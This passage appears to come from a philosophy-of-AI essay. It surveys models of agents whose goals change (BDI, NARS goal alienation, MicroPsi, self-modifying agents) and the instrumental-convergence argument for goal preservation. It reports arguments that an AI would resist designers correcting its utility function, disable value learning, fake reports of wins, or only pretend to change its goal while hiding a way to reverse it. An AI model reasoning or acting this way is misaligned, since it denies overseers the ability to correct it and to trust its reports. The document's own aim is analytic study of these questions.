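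*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that people with perfectly orderly preferences can fail this test. It describes an adviser who meets a student three times a week and always chooses the meeting place closest to where she has just taught.

| Day | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
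| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, a woman chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She has a clear ranking on any given day and always wants a short walk, even though her choices look circular overall.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. If a person has some orderly ranking at every moment, though not always the same one, then her choices must satisfy

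$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \leq 1$$

where $P_{AB}$ is how often she chooses $A$ over $B$. The adviser just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser, who chooses $A$ over $B$ 90% of the time, $B$ over $C$ 90% of the time and $A$ over $C$ 70% of the time, looks more consistent but fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. He can rank $B$ above $A$ at most 10% of the time and $C$ above $B$ at most 10% of the time. He therefore cannot rank $C$ above $A$ more than 20% of the time, yet he chooses it 30% of the time.

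They applied this idea to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. The rate of violations was around 5%, about what chance would produce. On this analysis, most of the apparent circularity came from people whose rankings varied from one choice to the next. The test does not show whether that variation was noise or a series of small changes of mind.

A person can pass the test without having orderly preferences. Someone whose preferences run in a circle half the time and in the opposite circle the other half would choose each option half the time in every pair. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so she would pass easily. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compared the method with a rival approach and highlighted the method's assumption that people draw at random from a mixture of preferences for each choice. *Intransitive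 and Transitive Preferences* also notes that Tversky kept his experiments short and controlled the context, which should have limited real changes in preference. His participants experienced nothing like the adviser's move from building to building.

Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task. They fitted a model in which people compare gambles feature by feature, which can produce either orderly or circular choices depending on how much weight people give each difference. The model described most participants well, and many of them failed Tversky's test in the direction it predicted, whereas purely random variation would not favour one direction. Other replications found very few people with the full pattern Tversky described. A few people may therefore have stable circular preferences between gambles designed to provoke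 them, but there is little evidence that such preferences are common.

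## Agent models in which goals can change

Computer scientists have designed agents that adopt, reorder and drop goals, so a formal model of an agent does not have to give it one permanent goal. The designs differ in what triggers a change, what determines the new goal and what stays fixed. The last difference matters most, because an agent that changes its goals to serve an unchanging aim has changed only its means to that aim.

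### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The oldest of these designs comes from philosophy. Michael Bratman, whose example of the drinker Sam challenged Davidson's account of akrasia, argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want both to hear a concert tonight and to work late, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she intends to go to the concert, she has new problems to solve, such as when to leave, and she stops considering options that would clash with it. Her plan can leave details to fill in later. Bratman thought people need such plans because they have too little time to weigh every option at every moment. People therefore tend not to reconsider an intention, though they can give it up if something important changes.

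Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are computer programs built on this idea. Their beliefs are their information about the world, their desires are states they would like to bring about, and their intentions are the desires they have committed to. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, decides which desires to commit to, makes a plan and acts.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out exactly when such an agent may drop a goal in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They defined a persistent goal as follows:

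$$\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) := \text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\ \wedge\ \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee \text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the agent and $p$ is what it wants. By the first two parts, the agent wants $p$ to become true and believes that it isn't true yet. By the third, the agent will not drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ never will be ($\Box\neg p$).

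Cohen and Levesque recognised that this makes the agent a fanatic. They therefore added a version in which the agent may also drop the goal when it stops believing some further condition $q$, which can be its reason for having the goal. Nora's goal of passing anatomy might depend on her wanting to be a doctor. When she no longer wants that, she can stop studying, even though she hasn't passed and still could.

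This works well for instrumental goals. But if she wants to be a doctor for its own sake, she can give up that goal only if she achieves it or it becomes impossible, and neither had happened when she left for the conservatoire. One could add the condition that medicine still matters most to her, but the theory doesn't explain what would make that condition false.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent that knows when it may drop a goal also needs to know how often to check whether it may. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated world. The agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by reaching holes, which appear at random and vanish after a while. Kinny and Georgeff measured the agent's effectiveness as the fraction of the available points that it scored.

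A bold agent picked a hole, planned a route and finished it before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming that nothing had changed. When the world changed fast, cautious agents could do better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. The longer planning took, the more the results favoured bold agents.

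A small calculation shows how the two factors interact. Suppose a hole is 10 steps away, planning takes as long as $p$ steps, and there is a probability $r$ that the hole vanishes when the agent is halfway there. If the hole survives, the cautious agent has planned nine times more than it needed to, which costs $9p$. If the hole vanishes, the cautious agent saves five useless steps but has made four extra plans, so it gains $5 - 4p$. Caution pays on average when

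$$r > \frac{9p}{5 + 5p}$$

If planning takes a tenth of a step, caution pays once the hole has more than a 16% chance of vanishing. If planning takes a whole step, the chance must be above 90%, and once planning takes 1.25 steps or more, caution never pays. (The calculation ignores better holes that appear on the way.)

Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that were bold but reconsidered when something relevant happened, such as their target disappearing. These agents did better than blindly committed ones, which suggests that even a firmly committed agent needs some signal to interrupt it.

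The agents in the Tileworld experiments changed targets many times, but their final goal was always to score points. The experiments are therefore evidence about how firmly an agent should hold its instrumental goals.

### Goal-driven autonomy

A BDI agent in its simplest form chooses among desires it already has. Goal-driven autonomy is a method for forming new goals when events don't go as planned. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described it in 2010 with a program called ARTUE, which they tested in naval strategy simulations. Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, describe another example, a program called MIDCA that builds houses from blocks while a hidden arsonist sets the blocks on fire. The method is a loop with four steps, which would run roughly like this in MIDCA's case:

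1. The agent detects a surprise. Its plan came with a prediction that the blocks would be intact, and one is burning.
2. It looks for an explanation, and concludes that someone is lighting fires.
3. It forms a goal that answers the explanation, which is to catch the arsonist.
4. It ranks the new goal against its existing ones, and puts the arsonist ahead of the next house.

An agent that revised only its plan would keep replacing burnt blocks. According to Hahm and colleagues, systems with the loop outperform traditional ones without it.

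The third step matters most, and in ARTUE it relied on rules the designers had written to link kinds of situation to goals. The loop can therefore produce a goal that nobody gave the agent for that occasion, but the designers decided in advance which kinds of goal were worth pursuing. Addison (2024), in *la VIDA*, considers a harder case, in which events invalidate the agent's goals and leave it little guidance about what to do next. She proposes that the new goals should be broadly useful in the agent's environment, draw on skills it already has and respect social norms. The agent still has to get those criteria from somewhere. This falls short of what philosophers usually mean by autonomy, which Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, describes as the capacity to give oneself the law.

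Catching an arsonist helps an agent build houses, so an observer would call it an instrumental goal. But a rule such as "if someone is lighting fires, catch them" can produce the goal without any record of its purpose. The agent might then chase an arsonist even when it had no houses left to build.

### Goals that outlive their purpose

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, made this loss of purpose a central feature of his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS never has enough time or memory to process all its knowledge, and new tasks can arrive at any moment. Users give it its original goals, and it derives others from them using its beliefs. Given the goal of opening a door and the belief that pushing the handle opens doors, it derives the goal of pushing the handle.

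A derived goal does not lead to action at once. NARS first adds up the evidence that the event would be desirable, and acts only if the total passes a threshold. Hahm and colleagues give the rule:

$$d = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5, \qquad \text{pursue the goal if } d > T_d$$

Here $f$ measures how desirable the event is on the evidence so far, $c$ measures how much evidence there is, and $T_d$ is a threshold that sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A goal with $f = 1$ but little evidence behind it ($c = 0.3$) scores 0.65, so NARS does not pursue it yet. If NARS keeps deriving the same goal from other goals and $c$ rises to 0.6, the score rises to 0.8 and NARS pursues it. If bad experiences later reduce $f$ to 0.6 while $c$ rises to 0.9, the score falls to 0.59 and NARS stops.

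From then on, the derived goal competes for processing time on the same terms as its parent goal. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang gives three reasons why NARS does not tie the two together permanently. Remembering where every goal came from would use too many resources. A derived goal may also be worth keeping after its parent has gone, since other goals may need it or the parent may return. Finally, the belief that linked the two may be false, so the parent is an unreliable guide to whether the derived goal is still worth pursuing.

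Wang calls the result goal alienation. A goal begins as a means, becomes an end, and may eventually interfere with the goal it was meant to serve. He borrowed the idea that means can become ends from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1937 about the "functional autonomy" of human motives. Wang's examples include art, music and games, which he thinks people first took up for practical purposes and now enjoy for their own sake. On this account, Nora might have started the cello to please her parents and kept playing long after their opinion stopped mattering to her.

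NARS can also lose its original goals, because it discards low-priority items when its memory fills up. Hahm and colleagues accept that over a very long life it may acquire entirely new goals and no longer desire the original ones. Their demonstrations are much more modest. In one, NARS derives the goal of jumping over an obstacle while trying to reach a finish line. In another, a simulated car handles goals that suddenly conflict. The first is ordinary subgoaling, and neither shows a goal persisting after it has stopped serving its purpose, so the case for goal alienation in NARS rests on how the system works rather than on an observed example.

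Wang also makes the stronger claim that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He argues that a system that could derive only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional program. That may be right, but a designer has other options. A system could check occasionally, when it had time to spare, whether an important derived goal still served its parent goal. Cohen and Levesque's condition $q$ is the kind of record that NARS does not keep. Keeping such records for a few important goals would take far fewer resources than keeping them for all goals.

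### Wang and Muehlhauser

In April 2012 Wang debated the safety of such systems with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Wang thought that the goals an adaptive system actively pursues will keep changing with its experience, so designers couldn't make it safe just by choosing its initial goals. They would also have to control its experience, much as one educates a child, and even that wouldn't guarantee safety.

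Muehlhauser (2012) agreed that a system's instrumental goals would adapt, but replied that an advanced system would have reason to preserve its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal that it still has. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, he would be fairly confident that it would do so, whatever route it took. Wang did not address this point in his next message, which ended the discussion. He wrote that they had made their different beliefs clear and could leave the arguments to readers.

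Several readers of Muehlhauser's dialogue objected that Wang never separated instrumental goals from final ones. One noticed that Wang's distinction between original and derived goals is similar but not quite the same, since it depends on where a goal came from rather than on whether the agent pursues it for its own sake or as a means to something else. If Nora now plays for the music's sake, her goal is final even though she derived it from a wish to please her parents. Muehlhauser's argument assumes an agent that keeps track of which goals are final. NARS doesn't keep track of this, so it might derive a goal of protecting something it wants, but it could do so as easily for an alienated goal as for an original one.

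Another reader complained that Wang had confused false beliefs with bad goals. I think this is the most serious objection. An agent with a fixed utility function can also be ignorant and short of time, and it will then make mistakes about how to achieve its goal without acquiring a different one. Insufficient knowledge and resources make it hard to keep derived goals in line with original ones. Goals drift only if the designer responds to this difficulty, as Wang does, by letting derived goals become independent of the original ones.

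A third objection concerned the comparison with a child. This reader argued that no upbringing could make people as self-sacrificing as worker ants, because some attitudes are innate, and that a programmer could build an attitude into a machine more firmly than evolution builds an instinct into an animal.

Later in 2012, Wang replied to related arguments in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*. In a passage quoted in an online discussion of the paper, he considers the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's claim that almost any advanced system will try to protect itself and acquire resources. Wang thinks such goals are very likely, but points out that people also have goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs. He concludes that designers should stop such goals from becoming dominant rather than from forming. He doesn't show how a designer could ensure this in a system whose priorities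 depend on its experience. He also concedes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that benign original goals can lead to evil results.

### Goals that come from needs

Joscha Bach's MicroPsi architecture, which builds on a theory by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, combines permanent drives with changing goals. In *A Motivational System for Cognitive AI*, Bach gives the agent a finite set of built-in drives, each tied to a need, and lets it learn its goals by reinforcement. Faudemay (2016), in *AGI and reflexivity*, groups the needs into needs of existence (such as energy and computing power), social needs (such as communication), and the need for new knowledge. When a need is not sufficiently satisfied, the agent forms a goal of addressing it, and its actions depend on what has satisfied that need before.

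In outline, the agent scores each possible goal by multiplying the urgency of the need by the chance of satisfying it, and adds a small bonus to the current goal so that the agent doesn't switch constantly. Suppose the need for energy has an urgency of 0.5 and the chance of finding a charger is 0.4, while the need for company has an urgency of 0.3 and the chance of finding someone to talk to is 0.9. The scores are 0.20 and 0.27, so an agent with no current goal would look for company. If the agent is already looking for a charger and the bonus is 0.1, that goal scores 0.30 and the agent keeps looking. The bonus works like a mild form of boldness. The multiple-goal pursuit model of human attention also multiplies value by expectancy.

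Faudemay suggests that this approach spares designers the difficulty of specifying a machine's goals directly. They still have to choose the needs and decide how strong each one is, and a badly chosen need could be as troublesome as a badly chosen goal. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (Hawes, 2011) treats encoding drives, generating goals from them and selecting a goal to act on as separate problems. Bach's agent is flexible in how it generates and selects goals, but its drives don't change.

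### When the world model changes

An agent that tries to keep its utility function unchanged may still have to change it. Peter de Blanc described how in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what kinds of thing exist and what states the world can be in. If the agent's utility function assigns numbers to those states and the agent then adopts a better model with different states, the function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. A person whose main aim was to save her soul might face one if she stopped believing in souls.

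De Blanc considered models with a finite number of states and looked for a way to translate between the old model and the new one. His method searches for the translation under which the two models behave as similarly as possible, so that an action has matching effects in both. The agent can then value a new state by the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s' \in S_0} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

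Here $U_0$ is the old utility function, $S_0$ is the set of old states, and $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is how far the new state $s$ corresponds to the old state $s'$, as a share between 0 and 1.

As a made-up example, suppose an agent believes that it lives in a corridor with a left, a middle and a right position, and it assigns a value of 1 to the right position and 0 to the others. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The translation might match the first, third and fifth to the old left, middle and right, and treat the second as half left and half middle, and the fourth as half middle and half right. The new values would be 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.

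The 0.5 for the fourth position is new, because the agent's old model had no place between the middle and the right for it to value. Another reasonable translation could give a different number. De Blanc's case therefore lies between rewording a goal and replacing it. When every new state matches exactly one old state, the agent only rewords its goal. When the match is loose, the translation rule has to assign values that the old goal left open. If the old states correspond to nothing, as with the soul, even the best translation may preserve little that the agent cared about.

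### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A utility-based agent might also change its goal deliberately. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents would do so if they could. In their main example, an intelligent program plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum value of 1 whatever happens. Its decision depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

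- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but does not take into account that rewriting itself would change how it acts.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how it would act after the change.

To see the difference, suppose the program expects an average reward of 0.5 a move if it keeps trying to win. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would average 0.1. Suppose each move's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a constant reward of 1 a move is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ in total.

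| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent's 1.4 consists of one more good move, worth 0.5, followed by bad ones. Everitt and colleagues proved the general results behind each row. For a hedonistic agent, setting its utility to the maximum forever is always an optimal choice. An ignorant agent may rewrite itself by accident, because it sees no loss in doing so. If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, then any modified version of itself it creates will also choose optimally by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

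The three agents can be equally good at finding the best option by their own formulas, so skill at optimising does not by itself determine whether an agent will preserve its goal. In these models, an agent preserves its goal only if it foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its current goal.

Holding on to a goal has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly written utility function. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to switch off the learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploring lowers the reward it expects. The result does not rule out other kinds of cheating either, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

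The guarantee also assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that it fails for agents with limited rationality. An agent that doesn't always pick the best available action may change itself for the worse, and the changed agent may go on to make worse changes. The damage can grow exponentially. In their model, other imperfections, such as inaccurate beliefs about the environment, did not produce this growth. A real agent might therefore lose its goal even though it was trying to keep it.

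### Has the fixed goal only moved up a level?

A sceptic could object that none of these agents really changes its goals. Something fixed in each agent determines what changes, and the sceptic can call that the real goal.

| Model | What triggers a change | What determines the new goal | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | A belief that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless | Deliberation about its desires | Its desires, in the simplest versions |
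| Goal-driven autonomy | A surprise | Rules linking situations to goals | The rules |
| NARS | New evidence and limited processing time | Existing goals and beliefs | The rules of inference |
| MicroPsi | An unmet need | What has satisfied the need before | The set of needs |
| De Blanc's agent | A new model of the world | The best translation from the old model | The translation rule |
| Hedonistic agent | A chance to rewrite its utility function | The function that will give the highest values | The formula for valuing the future |

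The objection works well against MicroPsi. One can describe Bach's agent as having a single complicated goal of keeping its needs satisfied, which it pursues by looking for a charger at one moment and company at the next. This description is informative because it predicts that the agent will drop any goal that stops satisfying a need. The objection also holds for the agents in Tileworld, whose goal was always to score points. The hedonistic agent is similar. It replaces its utility function because doing so scores well on a formula that it never changes, and one could call that formula a wish to be satisfied.

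NARS has no permanent top goal. Hahm and colleagues define the desirability of an event as the extent to which it would imply the system's "overall desired state", but that state is only the combination of the system's current goals, so it changes when they do. The system's rules for drawing conclusions stay fixed, but they are not goals. If an alienated goal conflicts with an original one, nothing in NARS ensures that the original will take priority.

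Any agent can be described as having a fixed goal, so a sceptic who insists that the system's goal is to follow its rules is claiming very little. For any way of behaving, Everitt and colleagues define a utility function that takes its maximum value whenever the agent's latest action is the one it was going to take anyway. Every agent perfectly maximises such a function, even one that acts at random or abandons a new goal every hour. In that sense people never change their goals either, since fixed laws of nature govern their brains. A fixed goal explains something only if it predicts which changes the agent will accept or resist.

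Some designers want a fixed level above the changing goals. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) proposes giving a self-modifying system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. A metagoal might require the other goals to stay much the same. But according to the paper, an advanced system can be expected to modify the processes that guide its self-modification as well, so the paper looks for guarantees, at least probabilistic ones, that the desired properties will survive.

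Formal models can therefore describe an agent that loses its final goals and acquires others without serving any higher aim. De Blanc's agent may do so when its old goal translates badly, and NARS may do so in normal operation. Neither agent concludes that its old goal was not worth having. NARS can stop pursuing a goal because the goal's priority fell too low while the system was processing something else.

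## Why a capable agent might protect its goals from change

An agent like NARS might lose its original goals over a long period of operation because nothing in its design protects them from change. A more capable agent might foresee this loss and prevent it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most advanced AI systems would try to do so, and Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012.

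The argument is one case of instrumental convergence, the idea that some instrumental goals serve so many final goals that almost any capable agent can be expected to pursue them. Similarly, most people want health and money whatever else they want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the idea is appealing because it lets someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals predict some of its behaviour, provided that the agent is at least minimally rational about means. The usual examples of such instrumental goals are staying in existence, acquiring resources and goal-content integrity, which the philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, calls desire preservation.

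### The argument step by step

Suppose a machine's only final goal is that there should be as many paperclips as possible. It has enough wire for a million, and someone offers to rewrite its goal so that it wants thumbtacks instead. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The machine's goal concerns the future. It cares how many paperclips there will be, as well as what it is making now.
2. Later on, the machine will act on whatever goal it has then. If it wants thumbtacks next week, it will use the wire for thumbtacks.
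3. Accepting the offer is therefore an act with foreseeable effects on the number of paperclips, just as selling the wire would be.
4. The machine has not changed yet, so it judges this act by the goal it has now.
5. By that goal, refusing is better, and the machine refuses.

| | Paperclips made | Thumbtacks made | Value by the present goal | Value by the proposed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
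| Switch | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

By the proposed goal the offer looks excellent, but the machine does not have that goal when it decides. In general, it will switch only if

$$E[U_0 \mid \text{switch}] > E[U_0 \mid \text{keep}]$$

where $U_0$ is its present utility function and $E$ stands for the expected value. The same $U_0$ appears on both sides, which is why the new goal usually loses.

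This also gives the machine a reason to stop people from changing its goal. If there is a 10% chance that an engineer will rewrite the goal before the machine starts work, it stands to lose 100,000 paperclips on average. It would be willing to give up almost that many to remove the risk.

Bostrom considers goal-content integrity in one sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy. The paperclip machine would allow its own deletion if a faster program with the same goal replaced it, but it would not allow its goal to be changed to making thumbtacks, even if that let it survive.

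Greater intelligence helps an agent predict which acts would alter its utility function, and *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* names this ability as one condition for protecting that function. But the argument also requires the agent to judge the future by its present goal, and the formal results on self-modifying agents showed that intelligence does not make it do so.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a superintelligent machine that makes paperclips could not realize that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to that goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström recounts answering that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. It must have had a more complicated goal, such as making paperclips until it found something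 worthier by some deeper standard.

This answer, like the sceptic's claim that every agent has some fixed goal, is informative only if the deeper standard predicts which new goals the machine will accept.

### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose, and gives four reasons:

- It may want to make an impression on others who can see its goals. An agent that nobody trusts could adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let potential partners check that it had done so.
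- Others may have preferences about its goals, which it may have reason to satisfy or to frustrate.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function may cost more to store than it is worth.

To illustrate the last of these, suppose a special rule about purple paperclips takes up so much memory that the machine makes ten fewer ordinary ones. The rule has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering, and if it does, a million paperclips are at stake. Keeping the rule therefore gains one paperclip on average but loses ten, so the machine deletes it.

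In a footnote, Bostrom adds the case of an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that the others had done the same. Bostrom points out that it could get the same result by always acting as if it had that goal. The untrusted agent could likewise behave honestly without changing its goal, but that wouldn't prove it will stay honest when cheating becomes profitable, whereas a visible change of goal might.

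Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this point with game theory. They expect most deliberate changes to an agent's utility function to happen when the agent expects the change to serve its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

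In the simplest example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she plays "Nice". Her playing Nice is worth 10 to the AI, and it loses 3 by giving the reward. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this and plays "Mean", which leaves the AI with 0. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that it hates breaking its word, Alice plays Nice, the AI gives her the reward, and it ends up with 7 by its original goal.

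The same reasoning could lead the paperclip machine to start caring about people. Suppose it knows that its programmers dislike its goal and will probably switch it off before it makes anything. It could instead adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. If they then left it running and it used half its wire for paperclips, it would make 500,000. If it kept the old goal, the expected number would be $(1-q) \times 1{,}000{,}000$, where $q$ is the chance that they switch it off. Changing the goal therefore gives more expected paperclips whenever $q$ is above one half.

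The machine would serve its original goal even better by only pretending to change, or by really changing but hiding a mechanism to reverse the change later. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake. The changed machine also has reason to search itself for such a mechanism, because reversal would work against its new goal. Miller and colleagues expect these precautions to be common among agents that change their goals, and point out that the resources spent on them make changing less attractive.

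The best change to an agent's goals depends on the situation. An agent that cannot bear to accept less than 80% of a sum may get $80 out of every $100 from an ordinary bargainer, but two such agents will get nothing from each other. Being unable to lie can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be weak or strong. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the surrounding fields if unsure which it is. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong when it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, an AI that cannot lie loses 50 on average, while one known to be able to lie loses 20.

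### Häggström's ultimatum

Another agent can also force a change. In a case from Häggström's 2021 book, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. The stronger AI can read the machine's source code, so lying would be useless. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain.

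The machine expects roughly zero paperclips if it refuses to change its goal and $10^{17}$ if it agrees, so it agrees. It has not decided that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. The same calculation normally leads it to keep its goal, and the outcome depends on how credible the threat is. If the machine thought that refusing gave it a 1% chance of escaping and later making $10^{20}$ paperclips, it would expect $10^{18}$ paperclips from refusing and would refuse.

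Häggström adds that his example works under causal and evidential decision theory, the two classical accounts of how to choose, but seems to fail under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. Roughly, under that theory an agent should follow the decision procedure that does best when others can predict what it will do. The stronger AI has no reason to make the threat if the machine would certainly refuse.

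### A goal lost in two steps

An agent that judges each change to its goal by the goal it has at the time can still end up betraying its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that weights both products equally, and each expects this to produce more of its own product. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

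Suppose war would leave 40 million of each product, while joining the third AI would mean 100 million thumbtacks and no paperclips.

| | War | Joining the third AI |
|---|---|---|
| By the original paperclip goal | 40 million | 0 |
| By the shared goal | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 million | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 million |

The allies join, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a clause against any later change its original goal would oppose. The derivation of goal-content integrity covers only the next decision, so an agent that wants to protect its goal permanently has to think further ahead.

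Fierce competition could change an agent's goal more gradually. If many equally advanced AIs are struggling to survive and the most trustworthy ones attract the best allies, each gains by shifting a little weight from its original goal to being a good ally, and any that hold back die. Miller and colleagues conclude that the survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, unless they can agree to limit how much of their goals they give up.

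### Strong and weak orthogonality

Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent agent understands game theory better and its intelligence therefore affects which goal it ends up with. They distinguish two versions of the thesis. If $C(e,i,g)$ means that intelligence level $i$ and final goal $g$ are compatible in environment $e$, the two versions are:

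$$\text{Strong: } \forall e\ \forall (i,g)\ C(e,i,g) \qquad\qquad \text{Weak: } \forall (i,g)\ \exists e\ C(e,i,g)$$

The strong version of the orthogonality thesis is that, in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The weak version is only that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. A brilliant paperclip maximiser surrounded by equally powerful rivals would not remain a pure paperclip maximiser, which counts against the strong version. It would keep its goal if it were by far the most powerful agent around and did not need anyone's trust, so the weak version is true of this pair.

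Bostrom writes that the combinations are possible "in principle", which is closer to the weak version. Armstrong takes the thesis to mean only that certain combinations can exist, not that they last, and the counterexamples don't refute that reading either. They count more against predictions that an AI will keep its original goal among other powerful agents.

### The timing problem

Under all of these exceptions, an agent should still judge a change of goal by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent may abandon its goal without justifying the change by that goal and still be instrumentally rational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality, so Southan and his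 co-authors ask whether it alone forbids an agent to give up its goal.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day but doesn't press it. The next day she does no painting, but she no longer has the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent who abandons a goal in this way does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

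Some philosophers favor a wide-scope interpretation of instrumental rationality. On this view, someone is incoherent if she intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it, but does not intend that means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, she can resolve the incoherence by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. Critics object that these options are not equally rational, and that giving up the belief seems worse than the other two.

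In the discussion that followed the article, one critic argued that Marian goes wrong on the first day, even if it is perfectly acceptable for her to drop her end later. On that day she still wants a blue wall, knows she must press the button to get one, and doesn't press it. Means-irrationality is the failure to take a necessary means, so it does not matter that she no longer cares by the time the wall would have been painted.

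Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means it needs, as Marian would if she threw away tomorrow's paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because once the goal is gone she can no longer fail at it. This exception is hard to defend from Marian's point of view on the first day, when she wants the wall painted, because throwing away the paint and leaving the button alone both lead to an unpainted wall.

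Other readers put the objection in terms of utility functions. An agent can add up the value of future states in two ways:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is how the agent values states now, and $V_t$ is how it will value them at time $t$. An agent that uses the first sum presses the button. An agent that uses the second has no special reason to press it but does have a reason to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, like the hedonistic chess program that rewrites its own utility function. These readers thought Southan must mean either the second kind of agent or one that hardly looks ahead.

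Southan replied that he was claiming only that it would not be instrumentally irrational for agents to abandon their goals. He was not predicting that they would do so or claiming that doing so would satisfy them. He also agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational.

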